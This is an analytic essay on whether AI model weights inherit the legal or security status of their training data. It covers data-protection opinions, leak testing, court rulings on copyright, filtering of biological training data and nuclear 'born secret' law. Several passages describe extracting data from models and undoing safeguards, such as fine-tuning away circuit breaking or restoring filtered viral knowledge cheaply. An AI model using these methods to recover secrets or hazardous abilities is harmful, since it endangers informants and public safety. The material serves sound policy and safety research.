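Suppose a hospital trains a model on a table of its patients and gives the model to a company that holds other data about some of the same people. In model inversion, the company uses the model and its own data to estimate columns of the hospital's table that it has never seen. Researchers have done this with models that chose doses of an anticoagulant, inferring patients' genetic markers from the model and some demographic details.

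The GDPR treats pseudonymised data, which has codes in place of names, as personal data even though only somebody with a separate key can tell who is who. Veale and colleagues argued that a trained model resembles the pseudonymised table, and that the other data an attacker holds about the same people resembles the key. It makes little difference if different organisations hold the two, because the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Breyer* (2016) that data can be personal even if no single body holds all the information needed to identify someone. Veale and colleagues thought that a model vulnerable to membership inference, which reveals whether someone was in the training data, would also count as personal data, because that fact is itself information about the person.

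The analogy fits the dosing model better than it fits a language model. A language model that has memorised an informant's name can reveal the name to someone who doesn't have table A, so the case for calling its weights personal data is stronger than the one made in 2018.

If invertible models counted as personal data, a company that received one might have to publish where the data came from. People can object to some uses of their data, and because every query uses the whole model, one objection might block all use of it. Veale and colleagues called that reading possible but "highly problematic". They also had doubts about their own approach, because they knew of no inversion attacks outside research and thought it arbitrary that people should gain rights over a model only if it has a security flaw. Labelling a model by what data can be recovered from it has the same weakness, since the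 label could change when somebody publishes a new attack, even if the weights stay the same.

### Hamburg's view that weights hold no personal data

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) took the opposite position in July 2024. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, argues that storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, because the model contains none. People's rights to see, correct or erase data would therefore apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model. The paper also argues that a developer's breach of the law in training a model does not make it unlawful for somebody else to use it.

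HmbBfDI bases its technical argument on tokens. A typical tokenizer splits the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The weights make "ller" a likely continuation of "Mü" in some contexts, while in others "he" is more likely, forming "Mühe", the German word for effort. HmbBfDI concluded that the model contains language patterns but no information about a person called Mia Müller. It also rejected a comparison with encryption because no key can turn the weights back into the complete training data.

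This argument would also imply that a paper report naming a secret informant contains no secret, because its individual letters carry no information about him either. The order of the letters reveals his name. If the weights make that order very likely after a certain prompt, someone can extract the name. Nobody can reconstruct a large model's whole training set, but one passage is enough for a leak, and researchers have since extracted a nearly complete novel from one model's weights.

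HmbBfDI's legal argument was that identifying people through a model takes disproportionate effort. The EU Court of Justice disregards methods of identification that are illegal or require too much time, money and labour. HmbBfDI reasoned that attacks on a model need rare expertise, that the attacker must have the training data to tell memorised data from fabricated output, and that bypassing a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany. This was a defensible description of the ordinary user in 2024, but it hardly applies to a foreign intelligence service, which has the expertise, ignores German law, and can check a name against its own files.

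Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) seems to have abandoned its 2024 view. *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's reply to a consultation by the German federal regulator, reports that the commissioner expressly gave up that view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. This account relies on two independent sources, not on a published retraction. HmbBfDI's web page about Meta's training also tells users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into models and that nobody can currently remove its influence. Influence is not quite the same as personal data, but the statement is hard to reconcile with the view that a model contains no information about anyone.

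BfDI (2025), the federal regulator, opened its consultation by saying that language models can reproduce personal information word for word. Pesch goes further, arguing that all the main pretrained language models are personal data because somebody will very probably identify at least some of the people in their training sets, if only by asking "Who is ...?" For a fine-tuned model, Pesch would focus on the fine-tuning data and how easily it can be extracted, provided that fine-tuning does not make the older data easier to extract. This is the right focus for the agency because all its secrets are in the fine-tuning data.

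### The European Data Protection Board's test

The national regulators disagreed, so Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, for a common position. It asked, among other things, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) concluded that it does not always do so, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects, and that regulators must assess each model case by case.

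Some models obviously contain information about a person, such as a model fine-tuned on one person's voice so that it can imitate them. For other models, a regulator considers three matters.

A model is anonymous only if the chance of getting a person's data out of it is insignificant, whether someone extracts the data directly from the weights or obtains it, even accidentally, by asking the model questions. This must be true for every person in the training data, so a low average chance is not enough if a few people are exposed.

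Regulators next assess the means that somebody could reasonably be expected to use. They consider how unusual the training records are, who can access the model, what else those people know, what an attack would cost, and how the technology is developing. They must also consider people who were never supposed to have the model. The EDPB allows regulators to accept different levels of testing for public and internal models, because an unknown number of people with unknown methods can access a public model, while only employees can access an internal one.

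The organisation responsible for the model must show all this. It should produce its risk assessments, a record of the measures it took during training, reports of who tested the model and how, and the ratio of training data to weights. The agency would do badly on this ratio, because its model has room for the agency's reports many times over. If the regulator cannot confirm from these documents that the organisation took effective steps, it may find that the organisation has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB adds that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

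The result is labelling by recovery with the burden of proof on the owner. Under the same rule, the agency's weights would stay Secret until somebody showed that nobody could realistically recover the reports. That seems better for doubtful weights than either simpler rule. It allows a lower label when the evidence supports it, which labelling by source never does, and it does not reward an owner for failing to check whether the data can be recovered.

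The EDPB opinion also covers models whose developers trained them on personal data unlawfully. If the data is still in the weights, an organisation that takes over the model must check how it was developed, and the original breach may make the organisation's own use unlawful. If the developer has since made the model anonymous and can prove it, the breach should not affect later use. Hamburg's data protection authority had already concluded that such a breach does not affect later use of any language model, without requiring proof of anonymity. If Secret reports spilled into training data, a classification authority could follow the EDPB and disregard the spill only after somebody has shown that the weights no longer contain the reports.

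### Anonymous for one holder and not for another

In July 2026 the regulators set out the general test in more detail in a draft, EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The consultation on it ran until 30 October, according to *Schrödinger's data* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin. *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from the Maltese regulator, IDPC, notes that the draft takes account of *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. That case concerned comments that an EU body had passed to a consultancy with codes in place of names, and did not involve AI models.

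After that ruling, the same information can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. If a hospital sends coded excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute, the data is personal for the hospital, which can identify the patients, but may be anonymous for the institute. If the institute is likely to pass the data to somebody who could identify the patients, the data is personal for the institute as well.

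American classification does not work this way, since a Secret report is Secret whoever holds it. But the approach suits decisions about moving weights to another network, because the people to worry about differ from one network to the next.

The EDPB's broad list of possible attackers includes rogue employees, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies, and it notes that the laws binding domestic agencies may not restrain foreign ones. It warns against assuming that someone lacks a motive. Regulators can normally presume that people obey the law, but not where there is evidence that the prohibition won't stop the people concerned. A contractual promise carries less weight than a law. These points would defeat much of Hamburg's argument based on the effort an attack requires and its illegality.

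The EDPB is less clear about how far good security helps. It says that only authorised users are reasonably likely to reach data with proper security controls. But in one of its worked examples, a research institute with state-of-the-art security still counts hackers and accidental recipients among the people who might see its data over a long period. The example is the better guide for weights, because they can stay dangerous for decades and could be stolen at any point in that time.

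For AI models, the main test is whether somebody can infer something about a particular person that depends on that person's own data. The EDPB compares what somebody could infer about John Smith from the model with what they could infer from a second model, trained in the same way on the same data without anything relating to him. If a guess about his health works equally well with both models, it comes from a general pattern and is not evidence that the original model holds information about him. If the guess works only with the original model, that model holds information about him.

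Differential privacy limits the difference between the same two models, but the comparison here removes everything that relates to Smith, not just one record. For an informant, that would mean removing every report that mentions him, whichever analyst wrote it. The test therefore suits an informant better than a guarantee covering single reports, although someone still has to find all the reports that mention him.

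An agency could also use the comparison for secrets that are not about people. To find out whether its model has learned a sensor's range from the training data, it could remove every document relating to the sensor, retrain, and see whether the new model still gives the range. The rule for persons would class the range as a general pattern, because the model would still give it after any one person's data was removed. At the $100,000 per training run assumed earlier, testing 200 secrets one at a time would cost $20 million, though the agency could reduce this by removing several unrelated secrets in one run.

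One of the EDPB's examples should not be carried over to classified data. In it, somebody uses data about a large organisation to estimate every employee's salary. The method gets one employee right but gives no way of telling which one, so it does not break the rule. That uncertainty would not protect an informant, because a foreign service that extracted ten possible names from the weights, only one of them correct, could investigate all ten.

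### The call to validate the tests

The draft guidelines require organisations to document their tests but don't explain how to design one or how much its result proves. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) addressed this gap in November in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*. They work at RISE, a Swedish state research institute, and developed the paper from their reply to the consultation. They want testers to treat an attack on a model as a measurement and to establish beforehand how small a leak it can detect, whether it tends to read high or low, and how uncertain its result is.

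In their first scenario, a membership test has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A tester who runs it on 1,000 training records should expect about one flag even if the model leaks nothing. Such a model would produce three or more flags about 8% of the time and four or more about 2% of the time, so a tester who wants to wrongly fail it less than 5% of the time has to dismiss totals of three or fewer. Suppose that three people really are exposed and the test flags all of them. About 37% of the time there will be no false flags, so the total will be three and the model will pass despite exposing three people.

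Testers can learn what their method can detect by trying it on planted leaks. The agency could write invented informants into copies of its reports, some appearing once, some ten times and some fifty, fine-tune a trial model on them, and ask testers who don't know the names to find them. If the testers recovered only the names that appeared fifty times, then finding no names in the real model would not show whether it had memorized an informant who appears once. Invented names may be easier or harder for a model to memorize than real ones, so the trial reports need to resemble the real ones closely.

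Brännvall and colleagues also ask what a regulator should test when a company offers a model only as a query service. Since the weights stay with the company, the regulator could test the service's answers, under the same limits that users face on the number of questions and on what an answer contains. But this test may miss what a determined user could learn by spreading questions over many accounts, or by keeping the answers, even after the service is withdrawn, and analysing them again when a better method appears.

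Weights that have left their owner are a harder problem, because the usual remedy for new attacks is to reassess the data periodically, and reassessment cannot recall a file. A developer might add a safety margin by testing against a stronger attacker than it expects. Brännvall and colleagues point out that this covers an attacker with more information or computing power, but perhaps not one with a better method. Differential privacy would cover both kinds of attacker, but Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said how small its parameters must be, so a company that uses it cannot be sure of satisfying a regulator. The agency would face the same uncertainty with a classification authority.

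They make sensible proposals and don't claim to settle the legal questions. The proposals would make testing slower and more expensive. A simple statistical model with a few coefficients may not need such testing, and they don't specify when documents about the training would be enough.

### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

In November 2025 two courts ruled, a week apart, on whether weights contain copyrighted works. They are usually reported as opposites.

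The Munich Regional Court decided *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple requests, sometimes with mistakes. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for the answers they request. The court compared the answers with the original lyrics, found that texts of that length and complexity could not match by coincidence, and concluded that the models' weights contained the lyrics. Although the weights held them only as probabilities, this counted as copying because EU law covers copies made by any means and in any form, including those that people need a machine to read.

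The court therefore found two infringements, one in the weights and one in the answers. A German copyright exception permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted that the exception can cover preparing training data, but not keeping the works in the finished model.

The High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November. Getty, a picture agency, said that Stability had used millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main copyright claims, including the one about training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by letting people in Britain download the weights. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in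 Britain would have infringed copyright. It did not argue that the weights contained its photographs.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an infringing copy. But it must at some time have contained a copy. On the evidence before her, training had changed the weights by exposing them to the photographs, but the weights had never stored any, so the claim failed. (Getty won a small part of its separate trade mark claim, over fake Getty watermarks in some generated pictures.)

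The two courts' reasoning was closer than their results suggest. Getty wanted the law to judge the weights by how Stability had made them, which is close to labelling by source, and the English judge refused. The Munich court inferred what was in the model from what came out of it, which is labelling by recovery. Both courts treated the contents of the weights as decisive, but they had different evidence about those contents. GEMA produced long matching texts, while Getty did not claim that any picture was stored. The statutes also differed, but the English judge might well have reached the opposite conclusion about copies if shown photographs that Stable Diffusion could reproduce almost exactly. The English judgment is therefore weak support for a general claim that weights never contain training data.

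Both decisions come from first-instance courts. The Munich judgment was not final when issued, and in December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". A Hungarian court has also asked the EU Court of Justice, in *Like Company v Google*, whether training a chatbot on press articles counts as reproducing them. The Court's interpretation of EU copyright law binds German courts but no longer binds English ones.

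### What each law would miss

The Munich reasoning supports finding that a protected text is in a model's weights if the model reliably outputs it, even if the court cannot point to where. By the same reasoning, the agency's lawyers could hardly maintain that a model that recites a Secret report does not contain it. But copyright protects an author's wording and not the facts, so it doesn't help when a model paraphrases the report. Privacy law covers facts in any wording, as long as they are about an identifiable person.

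| What the model gives out | Personal data? | Copy of a protected work? | Classified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pages of a Secret report, word for word | Only if they identify somebody | Yes, if the text is in copyright | Yes |
| The informant's name, in a new sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| The range of a secret sensor | No | No | Yes |
| The words of a pop song | Usually not | Yes | No |

A model could therefore satisfy both European tests and still give away the sensor's range.

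The privacy test comes closest, but its standard of an insignificant chance needs care when applied to classified data. The EDPB asks how likely identification is, and it treats the information's sensitivity separately from its value to an attacker. The American order requires an official to consider how much damage disclosure would do. A one-in-10,000 chance that a model reveals somebody's hobby is surely insignificant. If the agency's reports name 200 informants and each runs the same risk independently, the chance that the model exposes at least one is about 2%, and an exposed informant may be killed.

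## Keeping hazardous biological data out of training

The reports, patient records and song lyrics in the earlier cases all had owners who wanted to control them. In biology, much of the hazardous data is already in open databases and journals, so a model that repeats it reveals no secret. The fear is that a model trained on enough of this data would learn to help somebody make a dangerous pathogen, which no single paper would enable them to do. Because knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, some developers now leave such data out of training, a practice called data filtering.

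A developer who can show that no hazardous data went into training has a reason to release the weights openly, and seems to avoid the question of what classification they should inherit. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, notes that developers have sometimes justified open release this way. The argument fails if the model can infer the missing knowledge from other data, or if somebody can cheaply train it on the excluded data later.

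### How Deep Ignorance filtered its training data

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens contained more instructional and specialist material than the rest.

They built a two-stage filter. First, a language model compiled a list of terms from 24,453 biology documents released with the WMDP questions, the stand-in test for dangerous knowledge described earlier. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated how likely each of the remaining documents was to be unsafe. Because it processed only the remaining 8% or so, the classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for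 training.

The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the keyword search, 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the last phase. A milder version used the classifier in the last phase and removed only 5% of documents there. The classifier therefore kept nearly half of the flagged documents in that phase, which suggests that a keyword search alone removes a lot of ordinary biology.

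The effect of filtering was hard to measure with the original WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46%, while their unfiltered model scored only about 50%. They therefore made two harder tests. One left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The other didn't show the model the choices, and measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

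The filtered models did no better than chance when the choices were hidden. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than an unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking (called representation rerouting earlier). Filtering caused no apparent net loss on tests outside biology, which covered 53 academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

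### How long the effect lasted

Filtering held up much better than circuit breaking when the researchers trained the models further on the kind of biology text the filter had removed, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models that developers had tried to make safe after the initial training.

The researchers also trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. An organisation such as a hospital that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore undo circuit breaking without meaning to.

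Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of them held up against further training and supplied text used together.

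O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody with a search tool could read the same pages without a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model may also explain the pages and connect them. They see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private, which could connect a filtered model to a database of hazardous knowledge only when a trusted user asks. Retrieval on a classified network works the same way.

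In other researchers' experiments, filtering toxic text out of the training data did not reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works much better for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents than for general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, it should work well for an informant named in two reports and badly for a sensor's range that can be inferred from thousands of documents.

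Their models were also weak for their size and had not been trained to follow instructions. Multiple-choice questions measure recall better than they measure the ability to carry out a project. Other attacks might have recovered more.

Other developers have since had similar results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic's models. On a test of harmful capabilities, this reduced the margin by which accuracy exceeded guessing by 33%. If guessing scored 25% and the unfiltered model 55%, the filtered model would score about 45%, so much of the ability would remain.

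In January 2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. It found that filtering can tolerate errors in the labels that mark text as hazardous, if developers use enough computing power in training, and that it reduced unwanted abilities more in larger models. The second result is encouraging because one might expect larger models to be better at inferring the missing information.

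### The price of putting the data back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone able to train a model for 100 steps could probably continue for several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the data to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the Deep Ignorance training attacks would cost about $50 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable data. By these figures, the data cost about 4,000 times as much as the computing. The comparison is rough because the $200,000 also paid for writing the questions, but it shows that filtering works best against people who can't get the data. Most people can get published biology data.

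### Evo 2 and the viruses it never saw

Evo 2 is an open model trained on DNA to predict the next unit in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, it learned from about 9 trillion of these units, called base pairs, drawn from all domains of life. Its makers, Garyk Brixi and colleagues, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

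Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, report that the finished model did poorly on prediction tasks about viruses that infect people. ESM3's developers left viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of their protein model, and found that this version also did noticeably worse on tests about viruses.

James Black and colleagues then trained Evo 2 further on viruses of the excluded kind. The model got better at predicting human viruses, including ones not in the new training data, and improved on one related task. The exclusion was therefore at least partly reversible. But Maiwald and colleagues note that the experiment could not show how much of the lost ability had come back, because nobody had trained an Evo 2 without the exclusion to compare it with.

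Maiwald and colleagues closed that gap in October 2026 by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without filtering. Their narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect people, and their widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

Filtering weakened the models on viral proteins and left them almost unchanged on others, and the effect grew with size. One test asked models to rank changes to a protein by their effect, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Between the smallest model and the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it:

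share of the improvement that remained = 0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 36%

The share was 99% on other proteins. The 36% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 60%, but it is clearly above zero, so the larger filtered model had learned something about viral proteins from non-viral ones.

The losses also varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about three-quarters of the loss on a second test. On the ranking test, some families showed almost no loss, so a filter that looks effective on average may do little about a particular virus.

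Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but was only about $80 for the largest model. An attacker would also need the data and some skill in machine learning. These results are for small, specialised models, and making a pathogen takes much more than a model that scores well on such tests. Still, the results undermine the claim that filtering alone makes a biological model safe to release.

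### Sorting biological data into levels

If an attacker needs the missing data, it makes sense to control that data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy article in *Science* by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), proposes that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. The companion paper by Bloomfield and colleagues describes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the levels in the two systems do not correspond.

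| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which is most of biology | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, including whether they could spread to people | Only for users whose identity has been confirmed |
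| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people behave, including how easily they spread | Approval for the intended use, inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance, inside a secure environment |

The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Jassi Pannu, a co-author of both papers, estimates that the rules would restrict about 1% of biological data. The rules would apply only to newly created data, and everything already published would stay open.

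Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme sets a dataset's security level by what a model could do after training on it. This reverses the usual order. With the intelligence agency's reports, officials first decide that a document is Secret and then ask whether the weights should be Secret too. Under the scheme, two datasets that look equally harmless to a human reader could get different levels.

A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the detailed rules. Scientists would choose a level before collecting data, a committee would review the choice by a fixed deadline, and the scientists could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules because they consider existing policies too vague in requiring scientists to judge whether a result is "reasonably anticipated". Their own definitions of the four restricted levels use the same phrase, but they acknowledge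 that the board would need to specify viral families, types of data and quantities.

They also admit that the levels assume a model needs data closely related to the ability in question. This is why they rank laboratory measurements of what a virus does above its bare genetic sequence. Some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and they say the levels would need revision if that approach keeps improving.

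### What the proposal would do with trained models

Bloomfield and colleagues define levels for data but not for model weights. They do say that secure research environments should "bar the export of raw model weights" if the models were trained on high-hazard content, and should guard against extraction of the training data. Only BDL-3 and BDL-4 require such environments, so the ban would presumably cover models trained on data at those two levels. This is labelling by source for the most hazardous data. For other models leaving an environment, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest safety tests and conditions on use.

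They also argue that controlling data well would make it safer to release other models openly, because an attacker would lack the data needed to restore what a developer had left out. The experiments with protein models support this reasoning, though the two come partly from the same people, since Maiwald is a co-author of the companion paper.

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes controlling the models themselves in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary on the framework, NTI sorts tools into four risk levels. Its example of a high-risk tool is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with laboratory data about what those pathogens do. Training data therefore affects a model's risk level but does not alone determine it. NTI would rather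 let users query a model than release its weights. The commentary, written by a university researcher, expresses doubt that many academic laboratories would comply, because promotion committees reward scientists for releasing code and weights openly and nobody funds the long-term cost of running a service.

### Adoption so far

As of early December 2026, no government or database is known to have adopted the five data levels. More than 100 researchers endorsed a call for data access controls after a 2025 conference, but that is not an endorsement of these levels.

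The nearest US measure is a policy on high-risk life sciences research that the White House released on 28 July 2026. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that it restricts two categories of research and replaces oversight based on a list of pathogens with oversight based on possible consequences. That resembles the reasoning behind the data levels, but the policy governs experiments, and public descriptions of it don't mention model weights or levels for datasets.

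The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, already controls access to some data. Falvella (2026), in *Strengthening Trust and Leadership*, describes the purpose of those controls as protecting the trust of study participants. NIH could use similar controls for pathogen data, but it would need a different reason to refuse a request. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, in *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, urges Congress to create a single entry point for high-quality biological data and to set standards that make the data ready for AI. The entry point could also control access to hazardous data if it checked its users, but officials would have to plan for that from the start.

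### Whether weights should take the level of the data

There is a good case for giving weights trained on new BDL-3 and BDL-4 data the same level as the data. The data would be expensive to produce and would exist only inside a few secure environments. If a model trained on it could leave those environments freely, anyone could use what the model had learned from the data without getting the data itself.

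The rule would sometimes be too strict, because a restricted dataset may add almost nothing to what a model can do. Developers could check this by training the model with and without the restricted data and comparing the results on tests of hazardous abilities. Maiwald and colleagues did this with models of up to 3 billion weights, so it is practical for many specialised biological models. A small difference would be a reason for a lower level if the tests covered the particular viruses concerned, not just an average. For a large general model, a second full training run would usually cost too much.

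A more serious problem is that thousands of laboratories hold open copies of the viral genomes that Evo 2's makers left out. Under the proposal, those genomes would be unrestricted, so a model trained on all of them would be too, although Evo 2's makers considered such training risky enough to avoid. Restricting the weights on other grounds might not achieve much either, if somebody can add the public data to an open filtered model for less than $100. Restriction would still deter people without the skill to do this, and it might matter more for large models, which cost more to retrain.

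A model's ability to infer what was withheld creates the opposite error. The filtered protein models improved on viral proteins without having been trained on any. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) states that AI systems can only create applications based on what is in their training data, which is true only in a loose sense. A label based on source would correctly describe the filtered models as free of hazardous data, but only a test of what they can do would reveal the ability they gained anyway.

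The harm to medicine is harder to estimate. People who design vaccines need to know how viruses spread and escape the immune system, and data on these subjects makes up much of what BDL-3 would restrict. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) identifies excluding "large swaths of data" as the main way to prevent a model from learning such things, and notes that the most competitive systems depend on enormous general datasets. Adalja, Pannu and Inglesby (2026), in *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats*, call AI a powerful tool for developing treatments and vaccines. Pannu and Inglesby also helped write the *Science* proposal, so people can support restrictions without doubting the benefits of AI.

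Controlled access would preserve more of those benefits than filtering would, because approved scientists could still train models on the data. Developers may also not have to choose between a useful model and a safe one. Maiwald and colleagues describe a training method that concentrates hazardous knowledge in a small part of the weights. The developer can then remove that part for public release and keep the complete model for trusted users, much as an agency could withhold one programme's add-on.

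The hardest case is a new outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020. Vaccine makers were using the genome, and laboratory data that came later, before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The levels might have restricted much of the laboratory data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to decide to do so in January, before anyone knew how far the disease would spread.

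If weights inherited the data's level, the panel would also have to decide whether to release models already trained on related viruses. Those might be the most useful models available to vaccine designers, but released weights could not be recalled after the emergency. The panel could instead give hospitals and vaccine makers query access until the outbreak ended, but only if somebody had already built and paid for the service.

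## Nuclear secrets and dangerous abilities learned from public data

A biological model can be hazardous even if all its training data was public. American law also treats some nuclear weapons information as secret no matter who produces it. A company could train a model only on physics textbooks and published papers, then find that the model can produce information the government regards as classified. Classifying weights by their training data would leave that company's weights unclassified.

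### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the plutonium or enriched uranium they need, and the use of those materials to generate energy. This information stays in the category until the government decides that publishing it poses no undue risk, as it has for most of the physics of power reactors.

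Under the executive order on classification, information is classified only if the government owns or controls it and an official decides to classify it. Neither condition applies to Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton University analysis, that this information is classified from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person is a student working alone. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The order also says officials should leave information unclassified when in doubt, but that rule has no effect on Restricted Data because no official has to make a decision.

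The Act punishes people who communicate such information intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe somebody will use it to do so. Having the information is not automatically a crime. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the Act.

### United States v. The Progressive

The government tested that last power in 1979. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees for an article in the magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents. The government sued to stop publication. It conceded that much of the science was public but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". This resembles classification by compilation, except that no official had to approve the classification beforehand.

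Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979, with some apprehension, and the magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons in his spare time. The letter contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

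No higher court therefore decided whether the government may stop people from publishing nuclear information they worked out themselves. The injunction was one trial judge's provisional decision and does not bind other courts. It kept the information out of print for only about six months, because Hansen could do much the same work from similar sources. Several companies now train models on much the same public text, so if one model can work out a secret, others probably can too, including models made abroad.

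### When a model might be "born secret"

Zhang and Henderson think a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. They are less definite about the weights, and distinguish between open and closed models.

If a developer publishes weights from which the public can retrieve nuclear information, the model might be born secret from the moment training encoded that information. Zhang and Henderson add that this might apply only to the weights "attributable to the nuclear information". If the developer keeps the weights private and can stop the model from revealing the information, perhaps only the answers are secret.

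The suggestion about particular weights would be hard to apply because a model that infers a design from general physics may use the same weights to answer ordinary homework questions.

The distinction between open and closed models makes sense for the offence of communicating secrets, since a company that filters its model's answers communicates less. It makes less sense as a rule about what the weights contain, because the same weights would be unclassified on the company's server and classified once published. The weights on the server need protection too, since a thief would not run the company's filter.

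A ban on publishing weights would also raise free-speech objections. American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb was different, but his injunction blocked only one article on one subject. A ban on weights would go further in one respect, because a general model can also write software, translate letters and explain medical results. The government would reply that weights are a tool and that nobody reads them like an article. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Progressive case does not settle which a court would accept.

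The intent requirement raises a different problem. According to Zhang and Henderson, Judge Warren relied largely on the information's potential to cause harm when he inferred that the magazine had reason to expect harm. AI companies publish warnings that their future models may help people build nuclear and other weapons. A prosecutor could quote those warnings as evidence that a company knew the risk. If courts accepted that evidence, companies would have a reason to stop publishing their risk assessments.

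The doctrine would be difficult to follow even for a company that wanted to. Its staff could not tell whether an answer was Restricted Data without knowing the secret, and government experts might give the secret away by confirming it. If a model proposed ten ways round a design problem and an official asked the company to suppress only the seventh, the company would learn which one was right. A training run may also take months, and nobody would notice the step at which the model first became able to work out a secret. If the weights became classified at that step, every engineer without a clearance would have unauthorised access to them.

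Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear process for testing models, especially open ones, because informal talks with a few large companies will not help smaller developers. They also want tests of AI systems that do research with tools, since a system might reconstruct a secret that its weights do not contain. They end by doubting whether restricting information is the right approach at all. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information to show that the country needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. The government classified his work. His argument seems even better now, because a design is useless without the material, which is much easier to guard than an idea.

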